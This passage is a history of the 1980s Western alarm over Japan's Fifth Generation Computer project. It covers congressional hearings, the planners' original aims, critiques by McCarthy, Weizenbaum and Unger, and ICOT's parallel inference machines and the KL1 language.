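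The panel's executive summary listed computers, telecommunications, microelectronics, biotechnology and aerospace among the industries at stake, but not AI. The panel proposed mild remedies, including a cabinet-level review every two years and trade negotiations, and warned against protectionism. Frank Press, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, told the committee that the country's future performance would depend mainly on its own actions, and that "we can't blame others for our own mistakes".

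At House hearings on computers on June 14 and 15, witnesses discussed whether companies should do basic research together to keep up with Japan, according to the summary of the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computers and their role in energy research* (1983). Two weeks later, subcommittees of the same committee held two more days of hearings on *Japanese technological advances and possible United States responses using research joint ventures* (1984).

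Competitors who pool their research risk breaking antitrust law, so MCC's backers wanted an exemption from Congress, and the Japanese challenge gave them a strong argument for one. Senator John Glenn sponsored a bill to provide it, and his science adviser, Len Weiss, called joint ventures "a matter of survival" for high technology, as Multinational Monitor (1984) reported. Price of Control Data, which made supercomputers and competed directly with the Japanese machines, was one of the executives pressing for the change.

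By then the Pentagon's advisers were also mixing supercomputing and AI. In August 1983 a task force on "supercomputer applications", whose members included Inman, met at Stanford under the biologist Joshua Lederberg. The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983) record that one main purpose was to become more familiar with AI.

The full House Committee on Science and Technology held the best-known hearings, *Supercomputers*, on 15 and 16 November 1983. Its chairman, Don Fuqua, a Florida Democrat, opened them by expressing "the desire to be number 1" and declared that "Japan is threatening our entire computer industry". According to *Physics Today*, American companies had built 85 of the 87 most powerful computers then operating outside the communist countries. Fuqua's claim about the entire industry went much further than the Lax panel's warning,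 since supercomputers made up only about 1 percent of the computer business.

Jack Worlton of Los Alamos believed that without more federal support for research, Japanese and possibly European firms would overwhelm the American supercomputer industry "in the long term". Many others who were worried also did not expect Japan to take over large-scale computing in the next few years, but feared what would come later.

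Keyworth dismissed the dire predictions in his testimony to Congress. He said the government would keep buying supercomputers, supporting prototypes and paying for training, but he saw no need for a "crash" programme or another Manhattan Project. He thought companies should make their "own choice and judgment" about technologies and markets, and pointed out that they were increasing their research budgets and had begun to work together in consortia such as MCC.

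Keyworth did concede one weakness, a shortage of university teachers. The United States had produced only 225 PhDs in computer science and engineering the year before, and industry had hired nearly all of them. He promised to maintain the American lead in "ever-faster, general-purpose computing machines", which answered the Lax panel but not Feigenbaum's claim that the important machines of the future would be of a different kind.

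The same *Physics Today* article shows how an informed writer could conflate the two claims. It presented Feigenbaum as warning about a "new breed of supercomputers" and said that the Lax panel endorsed this assessment. The panel had not endorsed it. It had finished its report before the book came out, it was concerned with numerical machines, and at least one of its members doubted the Japanese AI plan.

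Further down, the article did describe two Japanese projects with separate budgets and aims. But it said Japan had revealed the faster supercomputers in October 1981, at what was really the Fifth Generation conference. It also attributed exotic electronics, such as gallium arsenide chips, to the Fifth Generation project, while Creative Computing, a few months later, attributed them to the supercomputer programme.

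There was some technical excuse for mixing up the two kinds of computer. The Lax panel and ICOT both expected future machines to use hundreds or thousands of processors at once. Research on connecting and programming those processors could therefore help with either kind, though a country's success with one did not guarantee success with the other.

### The assessments of 1985

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, took a calmer view. In 1983 it treated Japan's announced aims as part of a competitive challenge to the American computer industry, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned online history. Two House committees also asked the office for a full study of American research in computing and communications. It had begun work by November 1982, when the alarm was still growing, and published the results in February 1985.

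The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Technology R&D* (1985) acknowledged that foreign programmes aimed to challenge American leadership in some areas. But it called the American research system "remarkably adaptable" and advised that Congress's job was less to stimulate change than to remove barriers to it. The report also gave AI and computer architecture separate case studies.

Miller finished his study two months later. He acknowledged that it was "a deliberate mixing of two technologies", supercomputers and AI, and noted that the Japanese had kept them apart in two national projects. He justified combining them by arguing that better supercomputers would speed up progress in AI. Most of the study was about supercomputers, despite the words "Fifth Generation" in its title, and he called AI a "mystical art".

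Miller reported that many experts thought the Japanese had the ability, the will and the plan to overtake the American computer industry. He also thought Japan might have done everyone "a great service" by drawing attention to advanced computing, since governments and companies in America and Europe were now paying for much more of it. He expected tremendous technical advances by the early 1990s but was far less sure which country's companies would profit from them.

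## Did Western accounts match what the Japanese had said?

MITI's plans were available in English from the start. The committee that planned the Fifth Generation project published its aims in the autumn of 1981, in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). JIPDEC, the Japan Information Processing Development Center, was a non-profit organisation with government and industrial backing. Tohru Moto-oka, an electrical engineer at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee, whose members included Fuchi and managers from Hitachi, Fujitsu, Toshiba and several other companies. Western officials could get the text. One surviving copy of the 89-page booklet came from Mike Rogers of the European Commission.

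Most of the extravagant claims about machine intelligence in Western accounts go back to this booklet. It does not contain the prediction that Japan would dominate world industry, although some passages could suggest that to a nervous foreign reader.

### What the planners promised

The committee wanted the new computers to help with four problems it thought Japan would face in the 1990s. Productivity had barely improved in farming, fishing, distribution and public services. Japan had to meet foreign competition while contributing more to the rest of the world. It produced only about 15 percent of the energy it used. And its population was ageing fast, with 12 percent of people expected to be 65 or older by 1990.

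In its account of the project's background, the committee wrote that Japan had too little land to feed itself. Ten pages later, in its strangest promise, it reported "indications" that fifth-generation computers might make farming and fishing productive enough for the country to produce all its own food, but it did not explain how.

The committee predicted that machines' intelligence would improve "to approach that of a human being", and that their ability to learn, associate and infer would be "just like ours". Moto-oka went a little further in the conference proceedings. Gaines quoted him as writing that machine intelligence would "match that of a human being". The committee also expected robots with nearly human senses and intelligence in the 1990s, and imagined them nursing patients, catching fish and working in mines and outer space.

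Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported Japan's plan fairly when they told Americans that it was for computers that could converse, learn and make decisions. They may have been wrong to believe that the plan would succeed.

### Targets, money and chips

The committee planned to complete prototypes in 1990. Besides its targets for inference speed and translation, it attached numbers to several other goals:

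- **Stored knowledge:** a database machine holding up to 100 to 1,000 gigabytes, and a system that could find the knowledge needed for an inference within several seconds.
- **Answering questions:** a prototype for various professional fields, with a vocabulary of at least 5,000 words.
- **Speech:** a typewriter that took dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and corrected the speaker's errors, and a system that could tell a few hundred speakers apart.
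- **Pictures:** a store of about 100,000 images that the computer could use in its reasoning.
- **Games:** a program that played Go at "grade 1", presumably the first dan, the lowest of the expert ranks.

Western readers generally copied the numbers correctly, as the American intelligence staff did with the translation targets. But they left out how provisional the targets were. The committee wrote that rigid targets were difficult to set for long-term research, and it expected to amend the final ones along the way if necessary. It wanted ambitious targets because they would encourage original work. It also thought that learning early that an approach failed was as important as a success.

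The budget was even more provisional. In the panel discussion that closed the conference on 22 October 1981, Okamatsu, who directed electronics policy at MITI, said the ministry had 15 million yen that year to study the project, according to the published minutes (JIPDEC, 1982). It had asked for about 500 million yen for the following year and thought the first three years would need about 10 billion. The Ministry of Finance had not yet agreed, and the two ministries were arguing about it "day after day". He gave no total for the decade in that session.

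Feigenbaum and McCorduck presented their figure of $450 million as a plan announced in October 1981, which made the money sound much more certain than Okamatsu had. Funding in the first three years was about a fifth less than he had hoped for.

The planning report could also have prevented some of the confusion between the Fifth Generation and Superspeed projects. The committee had explicitly excluded the superconducting switches known as Josephson junctions and the gallium arsenide chips that *Physics Today* later attributed to the Fifth Generation project. Its reasons were that another project was already responsible for both technologies and that they would take too long to develop. However, the committee included a fast numerical computer among its 26 research themes and wanted links with the research on scientific supercomputers, so readers who thought the two projects overlapped were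 partly right.

### Original research, on Japan's terms

The committee said that Japan should stop playing "catch-up" and aim for leadership and creativity. Okamatsu made the same point at the conference, calling the new project a complete departure from MITI's earlier policy of developing computer technologies after other countries had announced them. He also told the foreigners that the government limited its support to basic research, where the benefits could be great but commercial use was a long way off.

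The planners wanted foreigners to take part. They proposed regular symposiums, joint studies of machine translation, and invitations to researchers from any country on the basis of talent. They also considered paying foreign institutions to do some of the research, but first wanted to consider carefully what it would yield. However, they preferred a national project, with "Japan having the liberty to decide its course". They recommended public relations work to prevent "misconceptions" abroad.

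The Japanese commitment to publishing the results was vague at this stage. Jacques-Louis Lions, a mathematician who headed INRIA, the French computing research institute, told the panel that he agreed with most of the project's ideas. But he could not tell whether a country that cooperated with Japan would get all the results, or what would happen once the work came closer to industry. Later in the session, Okamatsu said only that MITI intended to release information internationally "in some form on a continuing basis". ICOT afterwards committed more clearly to sharing its results with researchers abroad, partly to answer the charge that Japan took foreign knowledge and gave nothing back.

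Moto-oka ended the conference by saying, with what he admitted was a little exaggeration, that the project aimed to be "the space shuttle of the knowledge world". He was thinking of international cooperation. The Americans had invited others to propose experiments for the shuttle, and Japan might do something similar. Feigenbaum, who had lectured at the conference, and McCorduck later used the same comparison for a rival American programme.

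### Fuchi's narrower project

Fuchi (1983), in *The direction the FGCS Project will take*, gave a much more modest account than the planning committee, describing basic research with no commercial objectives. He saw logic programming as the "missing link" that could unite the fields of computer science. Logic would be used to represent specialists' knowledge and to guide the design of parallel machines. Because a logic program does not fix every step of the calculation, many processors can in principle follow different chains of inference at once.

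Logic programmers in the West understood the project in much the same way. Kowalski (1984), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, stressed the choice of a core programming language and its uses in AI, databases, software specification and parallel computing. He had helped found the field, so he had reason to welcome the choice, but he was also describing what ICOT's researchers were working on.

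Fuchi was blunter in an April 1984 interview with Ahl (1984, *Progress on the project*). He said he had long been sceptical of AI, though he had never thought it impossible. When Ahl asked about some of the applications in Feigenbaum's book, such as bigger catches for fishing fleets and better energy management, Fuchi thought it unrealistic to expect them from the ten-year project. He believed the technology would spread to more and more fields, but over a much longer period.

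Fuchi was partly correcting an American exaggeration, but he was also correcting his own colleagues. The 1981 plan, written by a committee he had sat on, included both fishing and energy and placed the benefits in the 1990s.

Fuchi said this while the project was still in its initial stage, so he was not making excuses after a failure. ICOT kept to his version. At the end of the project, *Aim of the Project* defined the goal as a new computer technology that combined knowledge processing with parallel processing, using logic programming. A Western reader who relied on the 1981 report would have expected a far broader programme than the one Fuchi ran, though anyone who read Fuchi from 1983 onwards had less excuse for expecting it.

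### Did Americans create the threat?

In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), the historian Garvey argued that the project "was no such threat". He pointed out that it was the first of Japan's post-war national computing projects to centre on basic research, and that it included no plans for commercial products, let alone for dominating the world economy. In his view, Feigenbaum and McCorduck made it look like another Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch alarmed Americans in 1957. In a 2019 article, Garvey described the project as open, international, devoted to public goods, and free from military influence and corporate profit motives. He wrote that American experts nevertheless portrayed it as an economic threat, and that policymakers across the developed world believed them.

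Good evidence supports much of this. Okamatsu and Fuchi both described basic research, and the committee's list of social needs included nothing military. The committee even warned against letting rulers use computers to govern people.

But the Japanese also wrote about national advantage. The committee said that the project would give Japan a leading role in computer technology worldwide, help its computer industry and provide "bargaining power". It did not say with whom Japan would bargain, or over what. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted this passage accurately, including the next sentence, about Japan's duty as an economic power to invest in such research. They then explained to their readers that Japan would gain "leverage over all kinds of industries, at home and abroad".

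That explanation went beyond the text. The committee expected the project to influence how other industries organised their research, and hoped it would serve as a model. Feigenbaum and McCorduck presented this influence as power over the industries themselves.

They stayed closer to the original when they wrote that Japan planned to sell knowledge as other countries sell energy or food. The committee had called information "a new resource comparable to food and energy" and wanted Japan to build industries around it.

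Garvey's point about commercial products is correct, since ICOT was to build prototypes. But the committee expected fifth-generation computers to be in wide use in the 1990s and to become the "core computers" of the decade, so someone would have to sell them. It also hoped that the computer industry would become the mainstay of all industry. Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who also lectured at the 1981 conference, thought the plan itself was the most valuable part of the project. He recalled in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the Japanese gathered the best available information, built a consensus and distributed the resulting plan "especially to Japanese industry".

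For the same reason, "free from corporate profit motives" is too strong. Computer companies helped plan the project and lent it most of its researchers. Several did so reluctantly, which suggests they expected little profit from it soon, but MITI wanted them to benefit eventually. Nakamura and Shibuya went further than Garvey in *Japan's technology policy* (1996), writing that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". This is hard to reconcile with the 1981 report, which listed meeting international competition as one of the four main purposes.

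Like some Americans, Norbert Szyperski, who headed GMD, West Germany's computing research centre, suspected a commercial motive. At the closing panel he called the project's name "a very good marketing idea". He could not believe that Japanese companies would wait ten years to bring out competing products, and he thought the project might turn out to be "something like big business". Schorr, from IBM's research division, was more relaxed, because he heard a plan for risky basic research and expected some of it to fail. Both men had just listened to the Japanese explain the project in person, well before Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote their book.

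Garvey is therefore right about the most alarming claim. Feigenbaum and McCorduck predicted that Japan would become the world's dominant industrial power, whereas the committee wrote of Japan's role in an "international division of labor". But the idea that the project was meant to strengthen Japan against its competitors came from the Japanese themselves.

| Subject | What the Japanese wrote | What a Western account said | Do they agree? |
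|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | It would approach that of a human being (JIPDEC) | Computers would converse, learn and make decisions (Feigenbaum and McCorduck) | Yes. The overclaiming began in Japan. |
| Economic power | Japan would lead in computer technology and gain "bargaining power" (JIPDEC) | Japan would gain leverage over all kinds of industries and dominate world industry (Feigenbaum and McCorduck) | In part. The Americans added the dominance. |
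| Commercial products | The project had no commercial objectives (Fuchi), but its machines would be in wide use in the 1990s (JIPDEC) | The project planned no commercial products and was no economic threat (Garvey) | On the products, yes. On the threat, only in part, because the planners also sought a competitive advantage. |
| Gallium arsenide chips | The committee left them to another project (JIPDEC) | They were part of the Fifth Generation project (*Physics Today*) | No. The magazine mixed up two projects. |

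## Who doubted the threat at the time, and were they right?

According to Birss, the Western computing establishment was sceptical when it first heard of the Fifth Generation project, but had largely changed its mind by the spring of 1984. One of those who changed their minds was Gordon Bell, a leading minicomputer designer, whom Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted expressing alarm.

Keyworth saw no need for a crash programme, and Schwartz thought the Japanese goals unrealistic. John McCarthy and Joseph Weizenbaum gave much fuller reasons for doubt in reviews of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, and made forecasts definite enough to check. In 1987 the linguist J. Marshall Unger argued that the West had misunderstood why Japan wanted the project. David Warren, a leading logic programmer, thought better of the project than any of them but also found much to criticise.

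### What engineers could plan and what they could not

McCarthy had drafted his review by early September 1983, less than a year and a half after ICOT opened, and *Reason* magazine published the final version in April 1984. He split the project into two parts and gave a separate forecast for each.

The first part of the project was to build parallel machines for logic programming. McCarthy called this "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt it would succeed. The second was to make the intelligent processing of knowledge the main use of computers, and he doubted ten years would be enough. Nobody had defined how intelligent the machines should be or what people would do with them. Some of the goals, such as common sense, also required scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule.

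McCarthy's own research field was common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. An expert system with a rule linking fever and a stiff neck to meningitis, for example, cannot account for stiff necks caused by sleeping awkwardly unless someone has written a rule for that too, and there is no obvious end to the rules needed. When McCarthy visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense and learned that nobody was. He added that the Japanese had contributed little to the subject, and that it probably did not suit engineers on loan from computer companies for three years.

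Both of McCarthy's forecasts were correct. Near the end of the project, Warren reported in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that ICOT's parallel machine had passed 100 million LIPS, the lower end of its target. But he also wrote that the original announcement had raised expectations that the project "could never have satisfied".

McCarthy may have made the engineering sound too easy. When the project began, the fastest Prolog systems ran at about 40,000 logical inferences per second, and large parallel machines hardly existed. Warren compared ICOT's feat to climbing Everest.

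ICOT also had to give up part of the original idea. In principle, a machine running Prolog could determine automatically which chains of inference to follow in parallel. In ICOT's language, KL1, the programmer had to specify this, and KL1 also lacked Prolog's built-in search for answers. Warren thought this made KL1 too hard to use for most programs, especially the complex knowledge programs the project was meant to run. He even thought it debatable whether ICOT's approach was still logic programming in the original sense.

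Warren's account supports McCarthy's reasons as well as his forecasts, and his criticisms carry extra weight because he admired the project. He wrote that nobody could plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that ICOT's fixed phases, milestones and promised hardware had kept it from changing direction. ICOT did wait for the results of one stage before planning the next in detail, but Warren still thought the framework better suited to industrial development than to research. He also saw the three-year staff loans as a handicap, and understood that ICOT could not choose most of its staff.

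McCarthy did think Americans had reason to worry. He wrote that their industry had serious weaknesses, some of which the Japanese had avoided. He joked that an American counterpart to ICOT, which had 40 engineers, would have 20 engineers and 20 lawyers if it reflected what American universities produced. But he objected to the idea that only one country's computer industry could survive, and remarked in his notes for the review that journalists hold a reader's attention by threatening him with death.

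McCarthy also explained why a moon-landing programme was a bad model for AI research. The Apollo planners could foresee the whole project and did not depend on new discoveries, so they could cut everything outside the plan. In AI, nobody could tell which research would matter. He pointed out that the integrated circuits of the 1980s came from an approach that the government had refused to support in 1960. He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and compete for money. He was not a neutral judge, since that system would have suited a professor with his own research programme, but his forecasts did not depend on the government adopting it.

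The British AI researcher Margaret Boden also wrote that progress in AI did not depend on the Japanese project succeeding. In *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), she expected solid progress in several core areas over the next ten years because researchers in various countries were already working on each of them.

### Remarkable hardware, but no thinking machines

Weizenbaum, who taught at MIT and had long criticized his own field, published his review in The New York Review of Books on 27 October 1983. He was unimpressed by the promise of machines that could reason, make judgments and understand language, because he had heard it before. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written that machines that think, learn and create already existed. They expected such machines to handle, "in the visible future", the whole range of problems people had applied their minds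 to.

Weizenbaum argued that the Japanese project was hardly ambitious if words like "think" meant what Simon and Newell seemed to mean by them, since American machines had supposedly been thinking for 25 years. But he considered the prospects for anything like full success "very dim" if "reason", "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings. He acknowledged that computers had made progress with written language and, in tightly controlled settings, with speech.

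He also expected the Japanese to build some remarkable hardware over the coming decade, "but nothing radically in advance of American designs".

That was a good forecast for the Fifth Generation project. Warren called the speed of ICOT's parallel machine remarkable too, but he wrote that fast general-purpose processors had caught up with the smaller machines ICOT had built for individual researchers. He thought it very possible that commercial parallel computers, such as those made by the American company Sequent, could come close to ICOT's best machine if they ran its software. He saw this as a general problem with special-purpose hardware, because ordinary commercial machines improve so fast that its advantage soon disappears. Weizenbaum had not given this reason and offered little argument for his hardware forecast, so it is hard to tell how much of his success was insight.

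Weizenbaum was also right that the project would not produce machines that understood in the ordinary sense. But he went further and said that Simon and Newell's ambition was as "absurd" in 1983 as it had been in 1958. He put no time limit on this claim, and the AI of the 2020s has shown it to be wrong. These systems can discuss almost any subject, write complex software and do original mathematics. Someone who shared Weizenbaum's views might still deny that they understand anything, but the ambition he called absurd was about the range of problems that machines could handle.

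This does not vindicate the Japanese plan or the 1958 prediction. Simon and Newell were decades too early, and ICOT relied on facts and rules that people had written down, whereas modern AI systems learn from huge quantities of data. But Weizenbaum was wrong to treat a long record of missed deadlines as evidence that the goal made no sense.

Much of his review was about whether anyone should want the world that Feigenbaum and McCorduck described, a question that would have mattered just as much if Japan had succeeded. He feared that people would lose contact with one another, and that most AI students at MIT and Stanford would end up working on weapons. He also asked whether the only choices were really that "we" win or lose.

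### The authors' reply

The magazine printed an exchange of letters between Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum on 8 December 1983. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called Weizenbaum the Torquemada of computing, after the Spanish inquisitor, and addressed the rest of their letter to "Dear Joe". They said he had been repeating the same attacks for ten years and that his friends in computer science were bored. They also joked that all work on the geriatric robot had stopped so that they could build him an expert system for telling "an obvious sendup" from the real thing.

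Feigenbaum and McCorduck did make one serious point. Weizenbaum had opened his review with a passage from their book about intellectuals who ignored the computer, and had shown that it could pass for a threat by Goebbels if one replaced the computer with Nazism. They suggested substituting "reading and writing" instead, arguing that writing had supported a great deal of the world's wickedness, yet few readers of the magazine would want to give it up. This was a fair reply to his moral argument, but it didn't address whether the Japanese project would work.

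Weizenbaum answered that there was no old quarrel. He and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than twenty years, he had praised Feigenbaum's research in print, and he hardly knew McCorduck. Learning that the robot was a joke did not reassure him, because he thought that people could and would build such a machine. He had called the aims of AI absurd and doubted that computers would understand, but he thought they could fake understanding convincingly. His review had described the robot as a device that would lie to old people by pretending to understand them.

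Weizenbaum then listed the points that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had not answered in their letter. They had written that the mathematician John von Neumann left a long published argument that computers would never be intelligent. Weizenbaum knew of no such document and asked them to identify it. He had also disputed their claim that computers produce information. He had argued that when a computer adds 2 and 5 to get 7, information is lost because nobody can recover the original numbers from the answer. That is true, though a person who needed the sum still learns something.

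The letters therefore did not address the substance of the review. Feigenbaum and McCorduck did not defend their prediction that Japan would succeed, and Weizenbaum did not press them on it.

### A friendlier view from logic programming

Warren had written about the project in *AI Magazine* in December 1982, before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out. He knew its technical basis very well because his own work had helped lay it. According to *Biography Summary*, a short biography of the Japanese computer scientist Koichi Furukawa, he discovered Prolog during a year in California in 1976 and took the idea home to the Electrotechnical Laboratory, where Fuchi also worked. The laboratory then acquired Warren's version of the language.

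Warren's later evaluation shows why someone with his background could view the project more favourably than McCarthy or Weizenbaum. He granted that the first published plan was "broad and fuzzy", had apparently grandiose objectives and generated a lot of hype. But he thought Fuchi's narrower idea, built around logic programming, was clear and far-sighted, and wrote that outsiders took some time to understand it. Anyone who judged the project by that idea had far more reason for optimism than someone who expected a machine with human intelligence.

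Warren ultimately judged the project "a considerable success" because he thought ICOT's research was as good as that of similar laboratories, including MCC in Texas and newer institutes in Sweden and Germany. This comparison is a sensible way to judge a laboratory, but it does not help much in deciding whether ICOT threatened anyone, since a laboratory can match its Western counterparts without being ahead of them. Warren also thought ICOT had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems and too little into knowledge software and applications, the part that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had expected to change the world.

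Warren was sympathetic to the project, judged it in hindsight, and worked in a field that had benefited from it. He credited ICOT with giving logic programming research a tremendous boost. But the project may also have hurt Prolog, which was a major AI language in the 1980s and is a minor one today. *The socio-historical trajectory of Prolog* (Fichen, 2024) linked the language's later decline to its association with the Fifth Generation project, and asked how unmet promises in AI affect the technologies used to pursue them.

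### Was the project really about Japanese writing?

In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, Unger (1987) made the most unusual argument. Unger, who taught Japanese linguistics at the University of Hawaii, thought Japan wanted intelligent computers because ordinary ones could not handle its writing system. On this view, the project was a response to a Japanese weakness, and Americans had mistaken it for a sign of strength.

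Written Japanese mixes Chinese characters (kanji) with two sets of signs for syllables (kana). The official list of characters for common use had 1,945 entries, far too many for a keyboard. Unger had argued in *Japanese Orthography in the Computer Age* (1984) that manufacturers could easily, though expensively, build machines to store and print the characters, but that no method of entering them was nearly as efficient as touch typing.

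The usual solution was to type the sound of a word and let the computer supply the characters. But many Japanese words sound alike. *Kikai*, for example, can mean "machine" or "opportunity", which are written with different characters. Choosing correctly every time without help would require understanding what the writer meant. According to Hannas (1988) in *Reviews (I)*, Unger argued that the script made Japanese offices inefficient, but the Japanese did not want to give it up, so they hoped that AI from the Fifth Generation project would let them keep it.

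Unger predicted that the project would produce interesting but limited results, none of which would justify the belief that manipulating symbols is enough for intelligence. "As an attack on the kanji problem, it is guaranteed to fail," he wrote. In the book's chapter *The Price of Tradition*, he recommended the far cheaper solution of using the Roman alphabet for computer work that did not specifically need characters. He claimed that any Japanese speaker could learn to do this in a few hours.

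Somers (1988), a machine translation specialist who had recently spent 15 months in Japanese company laboratories, called Unger's main claim "quite preposterous" in a review. He complained that hardly any of the Japanese statements Unger quoted supported Unger's argument. Several were about computers that untrained people could use, and did not mention kanji. Much of the project's research, on vision, speech and the representation of knowledge, had little or nothing to do with the script. Unger's own evidence also suggested that the Japanese were already solving the problem by other means.

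The 1981 planning report mostly supports Somers. The committee did want a typewriter that took dictation, which would have made Japanese much easier to enter. But the script was not one of the four national problems the committee gave as reasons for the project. Unger made the script the central motive, but it may have been one among many.

Unger was partly right. He correctly predicted that the project would fall short of general intelligence, though this was easier to forecast in 1987, when the project was halfway through, than in 1983. He was wrong to think that the script put Japan in such a difficult position. Software that was already common when he wrote let the user choose from a list of characters, so the computer did not have to understand the text. Unger wrote in *Handling Chinese Characters on Computers* (2024) that most Japanese users now begin by typing Roman letters. This partly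 follows his advice, although the software then converts the letters into kanji.

He had expected that AI's failure would push Japan towards the Roman alphabet because characters would cost too much, but this did not happen. His smaller prediction, that people who relied on word processors would forget how to write characters by hand, was more accurate. Even an enthusiast for the machines whom he interviewed in 1985 had noticed this and was not troubled by it.

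Unger's criticism of Feigenbaum and McCorduck went beyond kanji. In a passage that Somers quoted, he said they had overlooked Japan's isolation, its academic factions and the excessive influence of bureaucrats and giant companies on its intellectual life. Warren's remarks about borrowed staff and rigid milestones give this some support. But Warren also found that the project had left Japanese researchers much better connected to colleagues abroad, so the isolation was not permanent.

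### What the accurate forecasters had in common

Visiting Japan helped observers judge the project, but it was not enough. McCarthy, Feigenbaum and McCorduck all went to ICOT. Feigenbaum and McCorduck saw the shared Apple IIs and heard about the reluctant companies, but McCarthy learned something more useful because he asked whether anyone was working on the hardest problem. Unger interviewed people in Japan and read the Japanese sources, but still failed to show what the project was for. Weizenbaum described no visit, yet his ten-year forecast was one of the best.

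It helped more to separate engineering from discovery. A ministry can reasonably plan a faster machine, because engineers know roughly what they have to build and can add people and money if they fall behind, but it cannot plan a machine with common sense if nobody knows how common sense works. McCarthy made this distinction explicitly, so he could be confident about the engineering and doubtful about the discovery. Weizenbaum came close to it when he predicted good hardware and little understanding. Feigenbaum and McCorduck tended to treat the two as one, so every plan for a faster machine seemed to bring intelligence nearer.

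Both men also remembered earlier promises. McCarthy had noticed that publicity about AI seemed to return every seven years, until editors suddenly tired of it, and Weizenbaum remembered the boasts of 1958. McCarthy took this history only as a good reason to distrust deadlines, and kept trying to give computers common sense. Weizenbaum concluded that the goal was absurd, so his forecast for the 1980s has aged much better than his view of AI as a whole.

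None of these critics was impartial. McCarthy wanted more money for basic research, Weizenbaum disliked what he thought AI would do to people, and Unger had argued for years that kanji and computers were a bad match. Somers, who had no objection to the project, thought Western critics were wrong to assume the Japanese were naive. In his experience, they knew their goals were too ambitious, sometimes admitted it, and expected to achieve a good deal along the way. If so, a critic could be right that the project would miss its targets and still underestimate what Japan would gain from it.

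## What had the project achieved by 1992?

ICOT demonstrated its finished prototype at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992. Its engineers had built fast parallel machines for logic programming and extensive software for them. But hardly anyone outside the project used either, and ICOT had not produced the computers that many people in the West expected, which would converse and understand.

The first three of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's six claims concern the project and its machines, so ICOT's results bear on them directly.

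### Feigenbaum looks again

In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), Feigenbaum and Shrobe evaluated the project as it was ending. Both also belonged to an American panel that visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 and reported its findings in *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1994).

Feigenbaum and Shrobe were positive about the technology but not about its use. The machines reached about 150 million LIPS, within the planned range, and ICOT had built an "excellent system" for logic programming on parallel machines. But ICOT had built its applications only as demonstrations, and nobody had deployed them. The Japanese computer manufacturers had become disenchanted because ICOT gave them no stream of applications that their customers found effective, and because it had relied entirely on a programming language outside the mainstream.

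Feigenbaum is a good witness because he had called MITI's optimism "justified" in 1983, so the failures he admitted counted against his own forecast. As a pioneer of expert systems, he may have cared more about working applications than most logic programmers did.

### From one processor to 512

ICOT first built a single-user workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI). It ran an extended version of Prolog, and ICOT wrote its whole operating system in that language. The processor filled more than ten circuit boards in the first model and three in the second, according to a summary by ICOT's deputy research director, Koichi Furukawa, that Kahaner passed on. The speed at which a single processor performed inferences one at a time quadrupled about every three years.

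In the project's intermediate stage, the engineers connected PSI processors into a parallel machine called Multi-PSI. *Parallel Inference System*, ICOT's notes for the 1992 demonstrations, explains that they had to design only the network controller from scratch. Multi-PSI gave the programmers parallel hardware to work on years before the final machines were ready.

The final machines were called Parallel Inference Machines (PIMs). ICOT developed five models so that it could compare different ways of connecting processors. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives these specifications:

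| Model | Maximum processors | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of eight |
| PIM/m | 256 | A single grid |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of eight |
| PIM/k | 16 | One cluster, divided into four groups |
| PIM/i | 16 | Two clusters of eight |

The 1981 plan had called for one prototype with about a thousand processors. The five models that ICOT built had 1,056 in total, but the largest had only half the planned number. Keith Clark, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and otherwise one of the project's warmest admirers, asked in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (Clark, 1992) whether ICOT had needed to build five.

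### Did ICOT reach its target speed?

The project aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). Warren and several other foreign visitors credited ICOT with about 100 million, Feigenbaum and Shrobe reported 150 million, and ICOT gave a figure of about 250 million for a full-sized PIM/p.

Much of this spread probably arose because people measured different things. ICOT's figure was for "append", a tiny program that joins two lists. One processor performed 300,000 to 600,000 steps a second on this test, and ICOT seems to have scaled the result up to 512 processors. Furukawa's forecasts for later machines imply only about 200,000 steps a second per processor. At that rate, the same PIM/p would perform about 100 million. Real applications would presumably have run more slowly than append.

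All these figures are within the target range, though near the bottom. Furukawa expected a machine the size of one large cabinet to reach 1 billion by about 2000.

The unit used to measure the machines' speed is also in some doubt. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, called the machines "brilliant results" but remarked that ICOT's LIPS "may not quite be the original LIPS". One likely reason is that the project had changed languages. A Prolog system has to be ready to go back and try another rule when one fails, whereas ICOT's language, KL1, never goes back, so a step in each involves slightly different work.

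ICOT equated its 250 million inferences a second with about 3.6 billion ordinary machine instructions a second, or roughly 14 instructions per inference. The conversion in the American intelligence charts of 1983 had implied at least 10 billion instructions a second for even the lowest target. ICOT deserves credit for the good engineering that reduced the number of instructions needed per inference. But measured in instructions per second, the ordinary measure of computing power, its machine was less powerful than those charts had led American officials to expect.

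### An operating system written in logic

ICOT started with Prolog but soon found that it had no good way to describe a parallel machine's operating system, which is made of many processes that run at once and send each other messages. The researchers looked at work by Clark and his colleague Steve Gregory in London and by Ehud Shapiro in Israel. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT then designed a simpler language called Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of KL1. Furukawa considered it the project's most important achievement.

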